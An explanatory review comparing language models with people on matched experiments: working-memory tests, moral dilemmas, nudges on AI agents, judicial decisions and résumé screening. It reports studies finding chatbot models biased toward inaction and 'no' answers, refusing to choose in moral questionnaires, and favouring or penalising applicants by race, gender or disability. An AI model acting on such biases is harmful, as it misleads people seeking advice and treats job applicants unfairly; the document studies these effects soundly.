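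The third row comes from a go/no-go task, in which participants respond to one colour and hold back for another. People wrongly responded on 21.4% of the no-go trials and the large models never did, so the large models differ from people here because they performed better. Across all 13 tasks, larger models were not consistently closer to people, but distance from the human average measures resemblance and doesn't show which side did well.

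The tasks may also measure different things in models than in people. Psychologists class 2-back and digit span (repeating a list of digits) as tests of working memory. Scores on the two had a correlation of 0.317 across people but only 0.076 across models. Hou and colleagues also checked whether the usual groupings of tasks helped to predict the scores of unfamiliar models. The groupings reduced prediction error by about 3%, but roughly one in seven random groupings did at least as well. A good score on one "working memory" test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

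### How the two tests differed

No people took the text versions of these tasks, so some of the differences could come from rewriting the tasks as text. The text format gave the models a large advantage in several tasks. In 2-back, they could see all the earlier letters and their own earlier answers, and they had no time limit. In a test of learning a word list, the models gave 13.5 of 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. The list was still visible to the models, so they were copying it, and their score does not measure memory.

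This makes the false alarms in 2-back more striking, because a person with the whole sequence on paper and unlimited time would probably make very few. However, the people in the original experiment had practised the task and the models had not. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models failed such tasks because they misunderstood the instructions.

The choice of models limits the results more seriously. Fifty-one of the 54 had to answer directly, and only Qwen3 4B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 wrote out their reasoning first. All three are small, yet they were the only models that distinguished targets from lures better than people did. Of the 32 models that passed the minimum check, they were also the only ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. In this group, reasoning seems to have helped with 2-back more than size did, though three models are too few to establish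 that.

CogBattery included no closed models and no large reasoning models, the kind the leading AI companies now offer. Such a model would very likely do 2-back almost perfectly, since each answer only requires comparing two visible letters. It is much harder to guess how well its stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When does a failure count?

Some of the models' failures may come from auxiliary demands, as when a child fails a reasoning test because they didn't understand the question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) investigated whether such demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones.

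They tested each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. For grammar, they asked models whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" was more correct. They also looked at which sentence the model considered more probable, which doesn't require it to interpret a question. For analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing from a list. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they calculated a "demand gap" from the accuracy with the less demanding method (p₁) and the more demanding one (p₂):

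demand gap = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

A model that scored 90% and 60% would have a gap of 1.8, while one that scored 95% and 85% would have a gap of 1.2. The logarithms account for percentage points being harder to gain near 100%.

Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. The pattern was statistically reliable for analogies, grammar and predicting the next word, but not for trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The larger models tended to prefer the intuitive answer, $3, to the correct one, $1.50. The general pattern still matters for CogBattery because most of its models are small, and auxiliary demands would affect those the most.

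Millière and Rathkopf (2025) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers often question whether a model's success is genuine but tend to accept its failures at face value. They call this "auxiliary oversight". In one of their examples, people had outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

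Limited computation can have a similar effect. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in their head but can with pen and paper.

Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it uses a different method from people. A model with a general method for adding numbers can add, even if no person would do it that way. Unusual errors alone therefore don't show that an otherwise successful model lacks an ability. They accept human abilities as a starting point for studying models, as long as researchers don't require models to resemble people.

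One objection is that this reasoning could excuse any failure, because someone can always propose an auxiliary demand that got in the way. In a dispute about analogies, for example, language models did well on puzzles with letter sequences, but worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting, which the models did badly without other software. But people also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, and one could reasonably consider this part of solving the puzzle.

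Millière and Rathkopf say that something is a genuine auxiliary demand only if it worsens performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether performance improves. The second depends on how researchers define the ability, and Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a task demand is informal. The objection is therefore good against untested excuses, but much weaker once an experiment has shown that the model succeeds without the demand.

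CogBattery contains one case of each kind. When the researchers no longer required the models to state their confidence as a number, the models' ability to separate right from wrong answers improved to about the human level. In the 2-back task, forgetting can't explain the errors because the letters were visible, but the models may have misunderstood the task. Giving the same models practice with feedback would test this directly.

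### Moral advice that changes with the wording

Matched pairs are also useful for moral dilemmas, which rarely have an agreed answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether rewording dilemmas changed the advice of people and models. The biases it examined included omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better results.

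*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Cheung and colleagues. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems. People often prefer inaction to action, which is called omission bias, but the models recommended inaction even more. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People didn't have this yes–no bias, and Cheung told 404 Media that finding it in the models was "quite surprising".

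The models showed the same biases in an experiment with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and again with everyday conflicts from Reddit. The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but neither appeared in the version before fine-tuning or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases came from training the model to be a good chatbot. Companies commonly use people's ratings of answers for this training, so people may reward a kind of caution in a chatbot that they would not show themselves.

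A later benchmark, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested more models, eight in all, on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version has the friend waiting for your instruction and asks whether you will give it. In the other, the friend is about to act and you are asked whether you will stop them. If you answer "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second, so your answers can't reflect a stable view about what should happen to it.

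The share of pairs in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55.0% (Gemma 3 12B). Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. A model with a low rate can still give inconsistent advice. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of pairs.

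These rates can't be compared with human rates, because no people took the test. They also overstate how common the bias is across dilemmas in general. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which five AI personas with different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas. Because "no" always meant inaction, a model that preferred the word "no" would get the same score as one that preferred to do nothing. The earlier experiments had found both tendencies.

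The answer format can distort other moral comparisons too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing only the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' morality no longer held. Giving people and models the same wording doesn't solve this, because a label that people ignore may influence a model. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered. When a model refused to choose, they prompted it again to pick an option, a step with no obvious equivalent in a questionnaire for people.

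The choice of model can matter even more. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered moral dilemmas, with 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma. Asked whether to pull a lever in the trolley problem, which would save several people at the cost of one, GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge for the same purpose, GPT-4o never said "yes", while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. These results make it hard to say whether AI in general is more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.

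### Defaults and suggestions

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested newer models and had human results for comparison. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that influences which one people choose. The researchers gave 14 models a text version of a game from an earlier study of people. Players see a table of hidden prize values, spend points to reveal some of them, and then choose a basket of prizes. Some rounds start with one basket offered as the default.

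People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good choice, so always accepting it did little harm to their scores. People earned 175 points on average in these rounds, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179. A test that recorded only earnings would not have shown that people turned down about one default in eight while these four models turned down none.

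Accepting every suggestion is less sensible when the game picks the suggested basket at random. People chose the suggested basket 35% of the time when the suggestion came at the start of a round, and eight of the models chose it significantly more often.

The strongest reasoning models behaved more like people. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, suggestions or the highlighting of particular prizes. But this depended on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. With medium reasoning, all three models in this part of the experiment accepted defaults less often than people did. For GPT-5, medium reasoning in the default rounds cost over 100 times as much as minimal reasoning, so a company that reduces reasoning to save money may end up with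 an agent much easier to influence than the one in the published comparison.

Reasoning may not help against every kind of nudge. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents that choose products on a screen. The agents chose a preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning, compared with 50% when nothing was preselected. But more reasoning appeared to make them more susceptible to nudges that appeal to deliberate thought. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people who think longer would react the same way.

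## Federal judges and language models deciding the same cases

Legal cases seem easier to score than moral dilemmas, because statutes and earlier decisions indicate what the outcome should be. Posner and Saran took two experiments that other researchers had run on US federal judges and repeated them with language models. The leading models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Lawyers disagree about whether this would make the models better judges, and Posner has doubts.

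### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016) based the experiment in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* on a real case. An international tribunal had convicted the head of the Yugoslav army of aiding and abetting crimes against Muslim civilians, because he had supported the troops who committed them. The judges in the experiment had 55 minutes to decide whether to affirm or reverse the conviction on appeal. The main legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

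About half the judges received a precedent that required no such proof, which favoured affirming the conviction. The others received one that required it, which favoured reversing. Spamann and Kloehn also replaced the general with one of two invented defendants. One regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, while the other ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

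Spamann and Kloehn later gave the case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o on each of the four versions 25 times. These are the percentages of decisions that affirmed the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100 | 92 | 96 |
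| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88 | 61 | 72 |

Overall, the judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93% of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56% of the time. Students affirmed 77% of the time for each defendant. GPT-4o was slightly harsher on the sympathetic defendant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The precedent had the opposite pattern. When it favoured reversing instead of affirming, the rate of affirming fell from 92% to 60% among students and from 98% to 76% for GPT-4o. Among judges the rate rose from 65% to 86%, against the precedent, though this may well be chance.

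The judges' figures come from only 31 people. Most of the gap between them and GPT-4o is in the first row of the table, which covers about ten judges. In the other rows, the gap is 3, 4 and 16 percentage points. Three judges voted to reverse although their written reasons supported affirming. The percentages imply only eight reversals in total, so if the published rates count those three votes as reversals, voting mistakes may explain part of the apparent sympathy effect.

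The judges and GPT-4o also read somewhat different material. The trial judgment averaged about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o to process, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The judges could open the full documents but had less than an hour, so they can't have read much of them. GPT-4o's summary may have made the precedent's main point easier to notice.

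Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's written explanations, compared with 61% of judges' and 63% of students'. Sympathy appeared in none of them, although it seems to have influenced the judges.

### Prompting GPT-4o to decide as the judges did

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so neither the precedent nor the defendant made much difference to its predictions. The average gap between its affirmance rates and those of the real judges grew from 21 to 23 percentage points.

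They then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. This reduced the distance to 18 points, the smallest for any prompt, but GPT-4o still did not treat the sympathetic defendant more leniently. It had moved closer to the judges because the precedent no longer had a clear effect on its decisions. Its explanations often acknowledged the defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt.

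Another prompt included a well-known article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the case of trapped cave explorers who ate a companion. GPT-4o reasonably predicted how each fictional judge would approach the war crimes appeal. But Posner and Saran reported that they did not succeed in making it act more like the human judges.

They suggest that the model may have learned an "official story" from legal texts, in which judges simply apply the law, or that its developer trained it to respect legal rules. Later work indicates that the instructions also matter. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law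 and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

### A car accident

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment about an ordinary car accident, because a war crimes appeal is unusual work for a US judge. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had run the experiment on 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In the case, a woman is badly injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allows her the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

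The experiment varied three things, which gave eight versions:

- **The court.** In Wyoming, a firm rule says that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived.
- **The states.** The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
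- **The sympathetic party.** Details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic.

GPT-5 received the full materials 25 times for each of the eight versions and reached the outcome defined as correct in all 200 runs. Of the 61 judges, 52% reached that outcome, but the judges were not spread evenly over the versions. Giving each version equal weight, as in GPT-5's runs, raises the judges' figure to 61%, which is also the estimate in Posner and Saran's regression.

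Both averages combine versions with very different results. The last two columns show the percentage of judges who reached the "correct" outcome, depending on who was more sympathetic.

| Court | Accident in | "Correct" law | Injured woman | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 100 | 75 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 33 | 100 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 54 | 75 |
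| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 18 | 33 |

Posner and Saran think many judges wanted to avoid the cap. Only 31% of judges applied it, whereas 46% would have if everyone had followed the law as the experiment defined it. Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted in an earlier version of their paper that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, published by Lutzi (2023), they added that judges in the South Dakota versions tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. Both tendencies lead to the "wrong" answer in the last row, where the judges did worst.

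Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. In Posner and Saran's regression, judges applied the cap 21 percentage points more often when the driver was the sympathetic party. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points less often to 52 points more often, so it includes an effect as large as the one in the war crimes case.

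### Error or judgment?

The judges' response to sympathy counts as a bias only if sympathy should make no difference, and lawyers don't fully agree about this. Formalists think judges should apply the legal rules and disregard everything else. Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many of them think this is often good.

There is a strong case for calling the sympathy effect an error. Joining a reconciliation commission after a war doesn't change what someone did during it, and two defendants who did the same thing should get the same verdict. A judge who is influenced by sympathy but doesn't mention it also gives the losing side nothing to challenge. Some judges describe their duty in similar terms. In a 2025 discussion of the war crimes study with Rapoport, a law professor, the US bankruptcy judge Norton said that if the law compelled her to create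 a bad precedent, she would "hold my nose and do it".

In an early draft of their paper, Posner and Saran called the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also argued that because GPT-4o decided much as the students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes that the professionals differed from the students because they had better judgment, but experience might also make people more willing to act on their sympathies. GPT-4o resembled the students in how it responded to two features of one case, which is weak evidence that it shares their other limitations.

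The law in these experiments was also less clear than the scoring suggests. In the war crimes case, the precedent was persuasive but not binding, so judges could depart from it. Posner and Saran admit that remorse might have some bearing on the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes. They also doubt that South Dakota's standard gives only one correct answer. One judge who chose Kansas law under that standard pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. If decisions like this are legitimate, the judges' true score is higher than 52%.

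That defence does not work for Wyoming, where the rule was firm. Some judges may have mixed up the states, while others may have thought the cap unjust. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019, after the experiment, because it violated the right to a jury trial. We can't tell from the votes alone which judges made a mistake and which chose deliberately. It would help to ask judges beforehand which features they would openly defend considering.

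Researchers can compare models with the judges' average instead of choosing a legally correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for criminal sentences and found that every model was closer to the judges' average than the judges typically were. The paper infers that the models are closer to "any plausible ground truth", but this doesn't follow, because using the average as the norm treats any bias the judges share as correct. Suppose the judges' sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 12, a model always gives 70, and the right sentence is 50. The model is closer to the average than a typical judge is, but its squared error is 20², or 400, while the judges' mean squared error is 10² + 12², or 244.

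The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner set out his own reservations. He said that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, that courts belong to a complex institutional structure that would be hard to replicate, and that legal texts don't reveal how judges really decide. The first point also applies to people, since the judges in the war crimes case never mentioned sympathy. For close cases, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about it.

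Posner and Saran are also sceptical of a common compromise, in which AI handles the cases where emotion might cloud a person's judgment. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* includes a summary of their study that Claude drafted and they edited. Where Claude's draft suggested this use, they added that they doubted there were many such cases.

### What repeated runs can stand for

GPT-5's 200 runs all come from one decision-maker, so they should not be treated as a larger sample than the 61 judges. Posner and Saran accept this criticism and compare repeated runs to questioning the same person many times. They say they aimed to measure the model's average response.

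If a model makes no errors in *n* independent runs of the same prompt, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that prompt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For the 25 runs of each version, the limit is about 11%. More runs would lower this limit, but they would not show how GPT-5 decides other cases or how other models decide this one.

Posner and Saran also tested seven other models on the car accident case. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), GPT-4o (90%), o4-mini (79%), Llama 4 Maverick (75%), and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 (both 50%). Like the judges, several models were more reluctant to apply the cap than the law allowed.

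GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived. This gave the "correct" answer in every South Dakota version and the wrong one in every Wyoming version, so a test using only the South Dakota versions would have shown no mistakes.

Different models can consistently give opposite advice. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. According to their article for Vanderbilt Law School, which reports 158,388 decisions, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to advise breaking the contract and others less likely. Testing only one of these two models would have shown little variation and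 missed the difference of 96 percentage points between them.

Harvard Law School describes work by Carissa Chen, who asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the same model's answers could change over time and that irrelevant remarks could change them. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable.

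Chen's results don't contradict GPT-5's perfect score. The models she tested answered short questions about the meaning of words, while GPT-5 had detailed legal arguments. Also, repeated runs of one version of a model can't show what happens when the company updates it. Chen argued that a person would probably give the same answer six months later. That needs testing too, since fingerprint examiners who were retested after seven months changed about one in ten of their definite conclusions.

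## Recruiters and language models reading the same résumés

Hiring is a good subject for matched pairs because few people would defend an employer who treats applicants differently because of their names, while lawyers can argue about whether a judge should respond to a defendant's remorse. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good on average, some with names common among White people and others with names common among Black people. They then count callbacks, meaning interview invitations or other attempts to contact the applicant.

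### What employers did

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and gave one stronger and one weaker résumé a distinctively Black name. They chose the names using Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name and dropped any that people did not associate with the intended race.

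Among 4,870 applicants, employers called back 9.65% of those with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

Most employers treated the two groups equally, usually because they called nobody. About 8.4% favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that callbacks don't show who would have got the job or at what wage, and that some employers may not have noticed the names.

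*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much larger audit, with more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies and up to eight applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

Companies varied widely around this average. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one firm in a list that long. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall because the firms that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

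### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this design to test 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

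The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. Pairs with the same answer add equally to both callback rates, so the whole gap comes from the other 1,396:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test estimates whether an imbalance like this could be chance. If it made no difference whether a name was White or Black, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss. We would expect about 698 to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 19, so 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too many. The test usually expresses this with a formula, in which *b* and *c* are the two counts:

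χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four pairs for one posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval that allows for this. It runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

They describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the human one, but they give the gap in the audit of 108 companies as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues reported 2.1 points, which is nearly the same as the model's gap.

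None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 points (GPT-4o-mini) to 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Two more had small gaps in the same direction that could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested, and the other four had no statistically significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they train models after 2023. That is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so it can't show how other models of that time behaved.

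The gender results, which cover 13 of the models, show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other 12, ten favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two had no significant gap.

A model without a gap can still be sensitive to names. GPT-oss-120b accepted only the White-named applicant in 1,382 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 1,421, so its gap was close to zero. But its answer changed with the name in 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemma 4 31B had a significant gap of 0.67 points in favour of Black names, but its answer changed in only 2% of pairs. Some of GPT-oss-120b's changes may have nothing to do with names, because a model that runs on a company's servers can answer the same request differently even on settings meant to prevent this. Submitting each application twice under the same name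 would show how often this happens.

### Percentage points and ratios

The two human audits and GPT-3.5-turbo had similar gaps in percentage points but very different callback rates. The last two columns show the ratio of White to Black callback rates and the ratio of Black to White rejection rates.

| | White names called back (%) | Black names called back (%) | Gap (points) | Callback ratio | Rejection ratio |
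|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65 | 6.45 | 3.2 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1 | 23.0 | 2.1 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 92 | about 90 | 2.1 | 1.02 | about 1.3 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the least biased of the three by the callback ratio but the most biased by the rejection ratio, because it rejected so few people that two extra rejections per hundred made a large proportional difference. The ranking of human audits can also depend on the measure. Kline and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with a gap of 2.6 percentage points, or 17% of the Black callback rate, and another with a smaller gap of 2.4 points, but 23% of the Black rate.

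The gap in points also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a recruiter scores applicants on a bell curve and marks Black applicants down by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the recruiter calls back half of all applicants, the gap is about 4 points. If the recruiter calls back only a tenth, the gap shrinks to about 1.7 points, although the callback ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.19. A fair comparison would therefore have the recruiter and the model select the same share of applicants.

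### What alignment training changes

Developers train a language model to predict text, then usually give it alignment training, which adapts it to people's instructions, norms and preferences. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) investigates how alignment training affects hiring decisions. The researchers tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with 70,800 decisions per model. For each decision, the model read a job's requirements and two résumés and had to choose one candidate. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Because the candidates' qualifications also differed, the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of each characteristic.

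The human evidence comes mainly from *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments that were published between 2005 and 2020 and came from several countries.

| Compared with otherwise similar candidates | Employers' positive responses | Selection by aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
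| Female rather than male | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The directions of the effects in this table are easier to compare than their sizes. The human figures are ratios of response rates, and an employer could contact both applicants or neither. The models had to choose exactly one, so their figures are odds. A 9% advantage in odds means a model chooses the Black candidate about 52 times out of 100 when the two are otherwise equal.

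In the other audit, GPT-3.5-turbo gave applicants with White names only 2% more callbacks, but in the pairs where it accepted just one applicant, it chose the one with the White name more than twice as often as the other. The human benchmark also varies. At the companies that Kline and colleagues tested, Black names got about 8% fewer contacts, compared with the 32% in the meta-analysis.

To isolate the effect of alignment training, Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with versions without this training. Alignment increased the advantage of female candidates by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were small. The advantage of Black candidates, for example, rose from about 2% to about 10%.

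The models without alignment training also gave almost no weight to qualifications. Alignment training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the advantages of female and Black candidates therefore grew by only about 10% to 50%, while the disability penalty shrank by at least a quarter. Alignment training seems to have turned models that chose almost at random into models that used most of the résumé, including the demographic details. The larger absolute effects still matter to applicants, but the small effects in the models without alignment training don't show that they would have been fair recruiters, since they barely selected for qualifications.

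To look for the cause of the disability penalty, Wang and colleagues examined the alignment data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully public training data. Among examples about safety, content that advocated equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This fits their results, but comparing three groups in one model's data can't establish the cause.

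### How alike were the tests?

The employers in the human audits believed the applicants were real. They had a limited number of interviews to offer, and an unsuitable candidate would have wasted their time. In their audit, Gao and colleagues gave the models one applicant at a time and set no limit on "yes" answers, which may be why GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants.

The materials differed too. Kline and colleagues filled in online application forms and uploaded a formatted résumé where they could. Their paired applications varied in other details, because an employer who received two identical résumés would have become suspicious. These differences balanced out by chance over thousands of jobs. The models received a short structured profile and, from the job posting, only the company, job title, location and date. Many of the names came from the 2004 audit, one of the best-known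 experiments on discrimination. A model may have learned to associate those names with tests of racial bias. If so, its answers would be a poor guide to how it treats other applicants.

The answer format may also matter, since the models could answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers also switched off reasoning for the GPT-5 family. GPT-5's response to defaults and suggestions changed greatly with the amount of reasoning, so its hiring decisions might too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six answer formats on 210 résumés and found that pass/fail answers generally reflected differences in qualifications less well than numerical scores. When a model had to choose between two résumés, their order affected its choice. The paper found little or no bias from names in any of the four models tested.

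The human results may also partly reflect decisions made by software. Of the 108 companies in the larger audit, 83 used another company's online application system, and providers of these systems often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues concluded that the systems were not an important cause of the differences between firms. They calculated that the systems explained 0.1% of the variation, but the standard deviations they report imply about 10%. The lower figure seems to come from a misplaced decimal point, and 10% is still a small share.

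The change between GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer models is better established than any difference between models and employers, because every model received the same prompt. A direct comparison would give recruiters and models the same applications and the same number of places to fill. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) puts a model in the role of a recruiter assessing freelancers, using a method economists developed to study people. It leaves the systematic comparison with human recruiters for later work.

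### Ten audits, no agreed ranking

One audit may not be enough even to tell which model is the least biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models. In one test, the model chose between equally qualified candidates. In another, it described an imaginary person, and in a third, it interpreted whom a pronoun referred to. Eight of the tests detected bias. On the other two, nearly all the models gave neutral answers almost every time.

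The models' rankings were not consistent across the eight tests. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every test puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. It was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. For example, GPT-5.2 had the least stereotyped descriptions of people but one of the largest biases towards women in the hiring test. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped descriptions but no overall bias there.

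One possible reason is that the tests are noisy and the models too similar to rank. The hiring test had only 12 questions, and Guey and colleagues estimate that it would need about 38 to rank such similar models reliably. To test this explanation, they added six weaker models. Several tests then became more internally consistent, but they still did not agree with each other. This suggests that the tests measure different things, though with so few models the experiment can rule out only strong agreement.

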